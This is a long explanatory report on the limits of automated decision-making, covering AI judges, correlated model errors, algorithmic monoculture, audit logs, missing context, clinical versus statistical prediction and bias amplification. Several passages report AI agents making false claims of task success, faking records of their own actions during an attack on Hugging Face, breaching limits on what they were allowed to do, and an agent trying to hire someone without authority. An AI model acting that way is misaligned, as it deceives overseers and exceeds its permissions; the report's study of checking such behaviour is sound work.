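The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index. The judge opened the AI's work and the professional's in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The Center set the judge's threshold on four earlier agents so that its overall acceptance rate matched the human evaluators' 3.3%. When the Center applied it to two newer models, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%.

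GPT-5.5's figures work out to 43 of 240 projects accepted by the judge and 15 accepted by people, so the judge passed at least 28 projects that people rejected. A firm that sent clients everything the judge approved would send mostly unacceptable work. But the judge ranked the models nearly as people did, so it could still be useful for comparing them.

According to the Center, the judge missed such errors because judging the work takes the same skills as doing it. To catch the faked bathroom picture, a judge has to open the 3D project and inspect the shapes, and current agents are weak at operating such software. The judge's success on older models was also misleading, because its threshold suited those models' faults. Newer models produced work that looked better but was still unacceptable.

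Advani found a different weakness in AI judges when he asked five models to pick out false claims of success in the customer-service conversations. The judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had finished. Given one false claim and one true one, the best judge would have picked out the false one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A much simpler program, trained on the wording of past conversations, did far better. If staff could review only 10% of conversations, those chosen by the program would include 72% of the false claims, while those chosen by the best judge would include only 13%. However, half of the program's alarms were false, and it needs some new examples for each kind of work. All five judges date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better.

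Two capable models can make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, versus 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second set of 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, versus 13% at random.

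Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers, and a second model checks them by answering the same questions itself. If the checker also gets 50 of them wrong, it will give the same wrong answer as the first model on about 30 and approve those. If its mistakes were random, it would approve about 17. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, the checker should make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them may match the first model's.

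The 33% baseline exaggerates the problem somewhat, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people tend to choose the same ones. But tempting wrong answers can also win a majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the voting method could not identify which model was right.

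### When many firms rely on one model

A model's errors are harder to notice when a whole industry uses the same model. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) analyzes two firms that each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the best remaining candidate on its ranking.

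"Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare" proves that two firms can both end up worse off when they hire with the same algorithm. The proof needs two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, either ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the other firm's ranking is less accurate. Under these conditions, there is always some algorithm, more accurate than the human evaluators, that each firm will prefer whatever the other does, even though the two would hire better people overall if both kept their own evaluators.

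This happens because a shared ranking removes a second opinion. If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that hires second has to take the algorithm's second choice. With an independent ranking, it could often take its own first choice. The result doesn't hold for every accurate algorithm, since a nearly perfect one would find both firms the two best candidates. But where it does hold, neither firm can discover the loss by comparing the algorithm with its own evaluator, because the algorithm is better for each firm considered alone.

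Kim and colleagues simulated a similar market with real CVs. Twenty firms with the same vacancy each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had picked people independently at random. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, so the 20% probably includes some correct rejections. In another simulation, where each firm could hire only one person, hired applicants were more likely to get a job they preferred when firms shared a model. The firms did best with the latest models from different companies, whose accuracy made up for their similarity.

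Other researchers consider the danger modest. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that firms which gain from independent information will seek it out, so the freedom to share a model can do only limited harm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the greatest possible loss in one kind of hiring market and finds no grave risk there. Both papers concern the total value of the matches between firms and workers, and they are persuasive where firms can tell how good their information is, but real employers often can't. When one firm wrongly rejects an applicant, her success at a competitor may reveal the mistake. But if every firm uses the same model and rejects her, nobody sees how she would have done.

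### What logs make possible

Defenders of automation can reply that human errors go unnoticed too, and that software at least leaves records. An auditor can run last year's 100,000 refund requests through a corrected version of the software and list every decision that changes. She can also alter one detail, such as the customer's postcode, and see whether the decision changes. She can't test a clerk this way, because a clerk can't decide an old case as if for the first time.

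Yang and colleagues built a checker on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in an agent's report with the log of the agent's work. It found 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. Given the same logs but asked only whether it could find any such claims, the same model found 60%. So an AI checker can work fairly well if it has the right evidence and instructions on what to compare. The researchers designed the checker and labelled the claims they tested it on, so it may do worse elsewhere.

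Suppose the shop had a checker as good as this one for its 100,000 decisions. It would flag 870 of the 1,000 wrong decisions. It would also flag about 2,200 correct ones, since Yang and colleagues' checker raised false alarms on 2.2% of sound claims. Most alarms would be false because wrong decisions are rare. But if staff reviewed all 3,100 flagged decisions and caught 80% of the errors among them, they would stop about 700 wrong decisions, compared with 40 from the 5,000 reviews in the random sample.

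Records help reveal an error only if the error leaves a trace in them. If the software sends a customer a message saying a refund has been paid, but the bank's ledger shows no payment, a nightly comparison will find the mistake. But if the software refuses a refund because it had no information about the delivery van crashing, its log may be consistent and the same check may find nothing wrong.

The records also have to be reliable. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, into the attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face in July 2026. METR found clear evidence in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts that agents had faked records of their own actions. It is safer to check an agent against a record it cannot edit, such as the bank's ledger. To rerun old decisions, the shop also needs the original inputs and the same version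 of the model, which an outside supplier may have withdrawn. Even with both, a language model can give different answers to the same request.

An audit also needs someone with the time to read its results and the authority to correct the decisions. Under those conditions, the refund shop can find most missing payments within a day and pay the customers. An audit helps the bank much less with the good applicants it turned away, because rerunning their applications only produces the same refusals. The bank has to lend to some of them to find out who would have repaid.

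## Errors from missing context

Software can apply a rule correctly and still make the wrong decision because of missing context, meaning facts that bear on the decision but are not in the system's inputs. For example, a shop's software refuses a refund for a cracked kettle because the customer claims it 33 days after ordering and the policy allows only 30. The courier had held the parcel for a week, which extends the deadline under the same policy, but the delay appears only in the courier's records.

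### Why more data does not help

Let *x* stand for the facts the software has, *z* for the fact it lacks and *y* for the right answer (1 for "pay", 0 for "refuse"). The software has no basis for treating customers with the same *x* differently. If we score a prediction by its squared distance from the right answer, the best one available is the average of *y* among customers who share *x*, which statisticians write as E[*y* | *x*]. The lack of *z* then adds this much to the average error:

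E[(E[*y* | *x*, *z*] − E[*y* | *x*])²]

This is the squared difference between the best predictions with and without *z*, averaged over all cases. It is zero if *z* is irrelevant or if the software could work *z* out from *x*.

Suppose 10,000 customers a year claim a few days late, and 200 of them (2%) are entitled to their money because of a courier delay that doesn't show up in their files. If the software refuses every claim, it makes 200 mistakes, and if it pays every claim, it makes 9,800. Paying some claims at random is also worse than refusing them all, because each random payment has a 98% chance of being a mistake. No rule based only on the information in the files can get the average error rate below 2%.

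More records of the same kind do not change this. Going from a hundred past claims to a million would turn the software's rough estimate of how many late claimants deserve payment into an almost exact one, but the sensible rule would still be to refuse. A more powerful model with the same inputs has the same limit. Adding one column, the courier's delivery date, would remove all 200 errors.

The 2% error rate is an average over all late claimants. The software is wrong about every customer whose parcel came late, and if the slow courier serves a group of islands, the same islanders will lose money year after year. Confidence scores don't reveal these errors, because the software can give every refusal a score of 98%, which matches its accuracy over all 10,000 but is no lower for the delayed customers. A manager who reviews only low-confidence decisions would never see their cases.

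Real files often contain hints about the missing context. A postcode may suggest a slow courier, or the customer may mention the delay in her message, where a language model can read it. The argument against full automation therefore depends on important facts that the inputs don't reveal and that nobody can easily add.

### The broken leg

The American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A formula predicts from a professor's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema on Friday night. Someone who knows that he has just broken his leg will predict that he will stay at home. Broken legs are so rare that the formula's designer had no reason to include them, and a record of past cinema visits might not contain one. But the observer can make her prediction without statistics because she knows that a broken leg makes it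 hard to go out.

Meehl did not conclude that people should overrule a formula whenever they disagree with it. A broken leg justifies overruling a prediction that someone will go to the cinema because anyone can verify the injury and few would dispute its effect on the trip. A psychologist's hunch about a patient is harder to verify, and its effect on the prediction is more open to dispute.

Language models have changed part of this problem because they can take in almost any fact that someone puts into words. Meehl's formula had no input for a broken leg. A language model has been trained on enough text to predict that a person with a broken leg will probably stay at home, but someone still has to include the injury in the model's input.

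### The pneumonia model

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. The plan was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk ones at home. The most accurate models were neural networks, which combine the inputs through layers of learned weights that people can't easily interpret. On one set of patients, a network had a 0.86 probability of ranking a patient who died as riskier than one who survived, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted facts about the patient. Guessing would give 0.5.

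Another system in the project learned rules that people could read, including one that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) notes in *Transparent ML* that they also tend to seek help sooner. The models' inputs covered medical history, examinations, laboratory tests and X-rays, but not the treatment that followed. The models therefore learned how asthma patients fared when doctors treated them as emergencies, but a hospital deciding whom to send home needs to know how they would fare without that care.

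Suppose pneumonia kills 5% of asthma patients who get intensive care and 25% of those sent home, and that 95% of the asthma patients in the data got intensive care. Their recorded death rate is 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 25% = 6%. In the real data, 10.86% of all patients died, so a model would rate these asthma patients as at lower risk than average. A hospital that relied on this rating to send them all home would raise their death rate from 6% to 25%.

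An ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the problem. The test patients came from the same data and had received the same care, so the asthma rule made the predictions more accurate.

The researchers knew several ways to correct a neural network's treatment of asthma, but they decided against using the networks because they could not see what other such patterns the networks had learned. They chose logistic regression instead, where a person can find the weight on asthma and change it.

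Later work supports their caution. When Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on 14,199 patients, it again rated asthma as protective, and did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the 1990s network had probably learned similar patterns about chest pain and heart disease, but nobody knew because the rule-based system had no rules about them. The readable model scored 0.857, slightly better than the less readable methods it was compared with, so in this case the researchers could inspect the model without losing accuracy.

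No hospital used the neural networks to decide whom to send home, so the case was a near miss and cannot be used to measure actual harm. The researchers found the error by reading the rules, not by approving predictions one at a time. A doctor reviewing individual cases might have questioned a low score for an asthma patient, but would be less likely to question a pattern that medical training had not covered.

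The missing fact matters more for some uses than for others. In a 2022 talk, Caruana said that the same model works well for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. Insurers want to know how patients fare under the care they normally get. Data on how asthma patients fare without intensive care would be hard to collect, because it would mean withholding that care from some of them to see how many died.

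### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Someone could have recorded the treatment in the pneumonia case, but much of what experienced workers know is harder to write down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, we can pick out a friend's face in a crowd without being able to explain how.

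The economist David Autor applied this idea to automation in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014). Programmers can't write rules for a task that people can't explain, so computers took over routine calculation long before they could write a persuasive paragraph. Autor described two ways around this problem. Engineers can simplify the surroundings so that a machine needs less judgement, as in warehouses built for robots, or use machine learning to infer the rules from examples. Language models, which use the second approach, now write persuasive paragraphs easily. But the approach works only if the examples contain whatever the expert was responding to. An engineer might reject a hose clip because she remembers a similar one working loose years ago, while the company's files may record the rejection without the reason.

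Thubron reports in *More companies are rehiring workers they replaced with AI* that the data used to train Ford's AI systems lacked its veteran engineers' experience, much of which nobody had documented, and that this left gaps in the company's efforts to identify and prevent faults. Charles Poon, Ford's vice-president in charge of vehicle hardware engineering, said the company had not preserved this knowledge before many of the engineers left, according to Outlook Business' *Ford Calls Back Its 'Gray Beards' After Betting Too Much on AI*. Over three years, Ford hired, promoted or rehired about 350 experienced engineers. Rogelberg (2026) describes in *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* how they train younger staff, reprogram the AI tools and hold weekly reviews to find weak points in a design before it reaches the factory.

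In June 2026, Ford came first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's survey of new-car quality, up from tenth a year earlier. Ford credits the combination of people and AI, though the case is often told as one of people succeeding where AI failed. It also runs an AI inspection system with more than 1,000 cameras in 33 plants. Nobody compared teams that had the veterans with similar teams that did not, so we can't say how much of the improvement was due to them. Recalls are still a problem. Motor1 notes that Ford was on course for fewer recalls in 2026, though possibly with more vehicles affected. It adds that the veterans may be training their own replacements. If they get their knowledge into the tools, Ford will have less need for people to supply it.

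Software projects have standards that newcomers have to learn, and AI agents can miss them even when their code passes the developers' tests. For *Research Update* (2025) by METR, a testing organisation, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the original developers' tests in 38% of attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 attempts by hand and found none that the projects could have accepted without further work. Four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix such code, about a third of the time the original developer had spent on the whole task.

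METR read every task description and judged that none required private knowledge. Both projects are well documented and hold their discussions in public, so the agent could have found the standards it failed to meet. That is a different fault from lacking context that the developers had.

In a larger follow-up study, METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 pieces of AI-written code without telling them who had written it. They would have rejected about half of the code that passed the automated tests. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' strictness, since they accepted only 68% of the human-written code that their projects had adopted. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the agents got one attempt with no feedback. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the remaining problems. *For Coding Agents,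 the Repository Matters* (2026) found that few projects state any rules for contributions from agents, so there is room to improve the instructions.

### Project Vend

In 2025 Anthropic let an AI agent run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with the customers, who were Anthropic staff. Employees of Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, did the physical work. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that the shop lost money.

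Some of the losses came from missing facts. Claudius quoted prices for tungsten cubes, a novelty item popular with the staff, without finding out what they cost, and sold them at a loss. In other cases it had the relevant fact and did not act on it. Claudius kept charging $3.00 for Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that the staff fridge next to the shop had it for free. When an employee noted that nearly all its customers qualified for the 25% staff discount, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to please.

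Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the company supplied much of the missing context. Claudius got a database of customers and orders, a web browser for checking prices, and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. Anthropic also told it to check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic considers the required checks among the most useful changes, and compares them to the procedures that preserve a firm's experience when staff forget or leave. But Anthropic had also switched to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and the staff had grown tired of haggling, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the added information.

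Giving Claudius a manager, another agent running on the same model, helped less. The manager cut discounts by about 80%, but it approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds.

The remaining mistakes seemed to come from unusual facts that the agents had not considered. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a fixed price, and both agents were ready to sign until a colleague told them about the Onion Futures Act of 1958, a US law that bans such deals. Claudius, one of the agents, also tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, which is well below California's minimum wage, and it had no authority to hire anyone. The relevant facts were public in both cases, but the agents did not look them up because nothing in the conversation suggested that they needed to. A checklist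 would be unlikely to prevent such mistakes, because few people writing one for a snack shop would think to include onion futures.

Andon Labs has since moved on to full-sized shops and cafés where AI agents make the decisions and hire people for the physical work, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (April 2026) describes one of them, Andon Market, where an agent called Luna handles hiring, stock and prices. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) covers the same shop. Human shopkeepers also make mistakes like ordering too many candles, and without a comparable shop run by people, such reports can't show whether agents or people do better.

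### How much it helps to supply the context

The second phase of Project Vend suggests the objection that people can give the software the context it lacks. For example, the shop can connect it to the courier's records. Several experiments from 2026 show how well this works.

Supplying missing context can help a lot when that context is a company's own policy. In *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (2026), agents without access to company policies scored 30% on ten scenarios that depended on those policies, and often approved requests the policies forbade. Letting the agents search the company's documents raised the score to 70% or 80%, depending on the model. Giving them a store of company knowledge organised into separate pieces raised it to 88% or 95%. The test was small, and the researchers call the results preliminary.

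Extra documents do little when the agent can already find what it needs. Programmers often add a file that explains a software project to AI agents. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, 2026) found that these files did not generally raise agents' success rates and added more than 20% to the cost, though they were useful for describing unusual practices. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found no clear benefit in 288 runs, and traced the failures to the agents' lack of programming skill. Both results fit the formula above, in which adding a fact removes no error if the software could have worked it out from its other inputs.

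An agent with access to a fact may still fail to find it. In *WorkWorlds*, Hua and Lian (2026) rebuilt a pharmaceutical company from a real firm's records and gave three AI models eight tasks based on events there. In half of the 192 runs, the agent got only the files an expert had picked out, typically nine. In the other half, it got everything the employee doing the job could see, which for some jobs was 775 files. Agents met 76.7% of the requirements with the expert's selection and 68.0% with the full set. They read the evidence a requirement depended on 90.4% of the time with the selection and 72.8% with the full set. When they read it, they performed about equally well in both conditions.

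A firm that connects an agent to all its records can therefore expect the agent to miss some important information. Having an expert choose the files helps, but then a person is doing part of the job. Even with the chosen files, the agents failed to meet nearly a quarter of the requirements, so missing context was only one of their problems.

Stored information also goes out of date. *Experience Rot* (2026) reports that agents with experience from earlier tasks can fail where agents with none succeed, because they follow procedures that have since changed. Adding current documentation to the agent's memory file reduced the damage but did not remove it. Agents can also fail to consult documentation. In one task that depended on how a system numbers the days of the week, all 16 failures by agents without earlier experience happened because they assumed the wrong numbering and did not check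 it.

An agent that lacks a fact could ask the user for it. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested this with simulated users who left out some of their requirements. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while no other model did so in more than 5%. Of all the questions, 24% were about something the user had left out, and more than half were about something the user had already said. Even when an agent asks, the user may not know the answer. In one case the agent asked which year the user meant, and the users said 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024.

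Asking questions is least likely to help when the agent doesn't know that anything is missing. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 tasks and removed or blurred either the goal, the background information or the limits on what the agent was allowed to do. When the goal was unclear, the share of tasks completed fell by 57.2 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask. When the limits were unclear, agents completed almost as many tasks as before, but the share of runs that respected the limits fell by 73.0 points. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the agents' questions would allow much of the unfinished work to be completed but prevent few of the violations. An agent that opens a confidential file causes the same problem for an employer whether or not anyone told it the rule.

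### What people do with extra context

The argument for keeping a person involved assumes that someone who knows about the broken leg will make the better decision. Meehl tested this assumption in the same book that introduced the example. He reviewed about twenty studies that compared the predictions of psychologists and other professionals with those of simple statistical formulas, on questions such as which patients would recover and which prisoners would reoffend. In all but one, the formula did as well as the professionals or better.

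By the time Dawes, Faust and Meehl published *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), nearly 100 such studies had produced much the same result. In one study the paper describes, a formula correctly identified 83% of cases of progressive brain damage, while experienced clinicians working from the same test results identified 58%. When the clinicians also saw the formula's answer, they improved to 75%, which was still worse than if they had simply copied it. Dawes and colleagues concluded that people see too many exceptions to the formula, so their changes introduce more errors than they correct.

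*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies that compared professionals' predictions about health and behaviour with those made by formulas. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, while the professionals were substantially better in only 6% to 16%. The professionals did relatively worse when the evidence included interviews, even though interviews can reveal what a file leaves out.

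In many of these studies the person and the formula had the same information, so the results show how well each combined it, not that extra context is worthless. Grove and Meehl (1996) attributed the eight studies in which professionals did clearly better than the formula partly to chance and partly to the professionals having more data.

Bail decisions are a better test because judges see things that aren't in the file. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The researchers trained a model to predict from the file who would fail to return to court. To get around the selective labels problem, they used differences in how strict judges were. They estimated that by following the model, the city could have cut missed court appearances by up to 24.7% without jailing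 more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no more missed appearances. Judges had released 48.5% of the defendants the model ranked in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released did not return to court.

Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a second model to imitate the judges using only the file, and its decisions were better than the judges' own. When judges departed from their usual pattern because of the defendant's manner in court or something else outside the file, their decisions usually got worse. These results come from a simulation, and judges may have aims besides getting defendants back to court, such as letting a parent keep a job. The researchers found that the first model could achieve its gains while also reducing violent crime and racial disparities, but they could not test every aim a judge might have.

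Whether a person's extra knowledge reduces errors depends on how accurately it identifies the software's mistakes. Of the 10,000 late refund claims, the software wrongly refuses 200. A clerk who looks up each delivery date in the courier's records can correct all of them. Another clerk, who has no access to those records, might pay the 500 customers whose messages sound most sincere. If 50 of them had a delayed parcel, he corrects 50 errors and makes 450 new ones. With the 150 errors he missed, the shop has 600 wrong decisions, three times as many as the software made alone.

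## Bias learned from data and made stronger

Suppose the shop's clerks used to refuse refunds more readily to customers with foreign names, and the shop trains its software on their decisions. The software will learn to do the same, even if it is connected to the courier's records. Bias here means a systematic error or disparity that works against one group of people. Training can make the disparity larger than it was in the data, which researchers call bias amplification, and it can grow further once people start using the results.

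### How bias gets into the data

Sometimes the training data includes too few examples from one group of people. If only 200 of the shop's 50,000 past requests were in Welsh, getting those 200 right would barely change the average error, so training would do little to make the software read Welsh properly. Collecting more Welsh requests would help.

More examples do not help when the labels are biased, as with the clerks. A label is the answer the software is trained to imitate for a given example. If the labels are past decisions, the software learns what people decided, including their prejudices. In 2018, Reuters reported that an internal hiring tool at Amazon had discriminated against women. The *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) attributes such failures to developers who naively train tools on past data to predict who will do well.

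Bias is especially hard to notice when it comes from a proxy label, a measurable quantity that a system is trained to predict in place of the thing that matters. For example, a hospital wants to know who needs care but has better records of how much each patient's care has cost.

### The health-care cost study

Many US hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as a dedicated nurse and more appointments. Each place is expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find suitable patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used product with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

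The software used a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, to predict the total cost of the patient's care the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider the rest of the top 45%. Cost was a reasonable label because insurers already record it, sicker people usually cost more, and the programmes were partly meant to save money. Non-profit and government developers had made the same choice.

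The cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

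Both findings can be true because the health system spent about $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but poorer patients may struggle to reach a clinic or take time off work. Obermeyer and colleagues also point to evidence that Black patients trust the health system less and that doctors perceive them differently. An accurate forecast of spending therefore understated how much care Black patients needed. The software did not use race as an input, so deleting race from the files would not have changed its forecasts.

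To measure the disparity, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally sick. The share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers then tested how much of the problem a different label could fix. They trained three models in the same way on the same patients, then looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

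| What the model predicts | Share of all costs in its top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in its top 3% | Black patients in its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients, and the model was only somewhat worse at finding expensive patients.

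The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then used existing records to test a label that combined health with cost. This label reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758, and they hoped to build it into a later version of the product.

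The doctors who reviewed patients corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those among them with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%.

### How training makes a disparity larger

The cost software reproduced a disparity that was already in the spending data. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, showed that a model can also make a disparity larger. They trained a model to describe what was happening in a photograph and who was doing it, then measured how strongly it linked each activity with women or men:

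b(activity, women) = photographs of women doing it ÷ photographs of women or men doing it

Women were 66% of the people cooking in the training photographs, but 84% in the model's descriptions of new ones. Amplification is the difference between the two figures, here 18 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues calculated this difference for the gender that the training data favoured in each of 212 activities, and the average was 5.0 points. Results varied a lot between activities. The model strengthened the existing bias in only about 46% of them, but it raised men's share of "tuning" from 88% to 100%.

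Training a model for accuracy can amplify bias by itself. Suppose two-thirds of the people cooking in the training photographs are women, and in a new photograph the cook's back is turned, so the model has only that proportion to go on. If it labels such cooks "woman" at random two-thirds of the time, it will be right 56% of the time. If it always labels them "woman", it will be right 67% of the time. Training therefore favors always choosing "woman", so the model labels 100% of these cooks as women when only 67% are. If half the photographs show the cook clearly and half don't, the model will label about 83% of all cooks as women.

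Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested this explanation. They trained a model to judge whether a set of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Half the sets were sad, but the researchers labelled 53% of them sad in the training data. When the labels were otherwise correct, the model also called 53% of sets sad. When the labels were otherwise random, and so unrelated to the faces, the model called every set sad. Amplification should therefore be worst where the evidence is poor, which is also where an employer might most want help with a decision.

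Zhao and colleagues' measure has flaws that can hide amplification or misidentify its cause. *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) re-examined a second model from the same study, which recognised objects in a set of photographs with about 2.5 times as many men as women. Men appeared in 56% of the photographs with ovens, and the measure treats anything over half as a bias towards men. But men were 71% of the people in the whole set, so ovens were associated with women. When the model strengthened that association, the measure recorded a reduction in bias.

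The measure also doesn't show which way an association works. The model raised men's share of the photographs with keyboards from 70% to 83% because it too often labelled people near keyboards as men, even though it detected too few keyboards in photographs of men. The same increase could have come from detecting keyboards that weren't there in photographs of men, so a developer relying on the measure might have worked on the keyboard detector instead of the gender labelling.

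Wang and Russakovsky therefore compare each prediction with the truth and measure the two directions separately:

- to test whether a person's group affects the predicted task: Δ = P(predicted task | group) − P(task | group)
- to test whether the task affects the predicted group: Δ = P(predicted group | task) − P(group | task)

For each pair of group and task, Δ keeps its sign if the two occur together more often than chance would predict, and has its sign reversed if they don't. The score is the average of these values over all pairs. Suppose 75% of women and 25% of men in a set of photographs are painting, and a model predicts 90% and 10%. For women, Δ is 0.90 − 0.75 = +0.15. For men, Δ is 0.10 − 0.25 = −0.15, which becomes +0.15 because men and painting occur together less often than chance would predict. The amplification score is therefore 0.15.

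Some amplification is easy to remove. The object model labelled 75.6% of the photographs as showing men, but only 71.2% did. Wang and Russakovsky moved the model's cutoff for predicting "man" so that the two shares matched, and amplification on the original measure fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Zhao and colleagues' remedy, which adjusts all the predictions together to match the training data, had reduced it only to 0.021.

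The survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) points out that removing amplification still leaves any bias already in the data. A model that predicted every patient's costs perfectly would have zero amplification but would still overlook Black patients who needed care. Wang and Russakovsky therefore consider their measure of amplification less suitable for decisions about who gets scarce resources.

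### Feedback loops

When people act on a system's outputs, their actions can produce the data it is next trained on. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but police records list 60 incidents in the first and 40 in the second, perhaps because officers used to patrol the first more often. Software sends every patrol to the district with more records. Officers find 100 new incidents there and none in the second, which nobody is patrolling. The first district now has 160 of the 200 records, or 80%, and after another 100 incidents are recorded there it will have 87%. The police will think the software works, because they find crime wherever it sends them.

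Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed a milder rule that divides patrols in proportion to the records. They modelled this rule as an urn with red balls for one district and black balls for the other. Each day, the colour of a ball drawn at random decides where the officer goes. The ball goes back, and if the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour is added.

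If the districts have equal crime, the share of red balls eventually settles at a random value that depends on the starting mix. From 60 red and 40 black, it will probably end up between 50% and 70%. The imbalance doesn't keep growing in this case, but the new records don't correct it either, so the police never learn that crime is equal.

In a model by Ensign and colleagues, if crime differs at all between two districts, the district with more of it eventually gets every patrol. They give the example of an officer who finds crime on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other. But their proof concerns the very long run. In the model, if these two districts started with 100 records each, it would take trillions of records before the higher-crime district had even 90% of them.

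The process is much faster when the crime rates are further apart and the software discards old records, as real products do. Ensign and colleagues simulated 1,000 days of patrols using data from Oakland, California. One area had 609 recorded drug incidents and another had seven, though estimates based on public health data suggest drug use was only about 1.6 times as high in the first. The first area should have received 61% of the patrols, but the simulation moved towards sending all of them there.

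Crimes that residents report themselves don't depend on where the police patrol. Including these reports in the data reduced the error but did not remove it. Ensign and colleagues propose discarding records of the incidents officers discover, in proportion to the share of patrols each district gets. If one of two districts gets 90% of patrols, the software ignores 90% of the incidents officers discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. In the simulations, this brought the patrols close to the correct shares. The method assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go, which Ensign and colleagues see many reasons to doubt.

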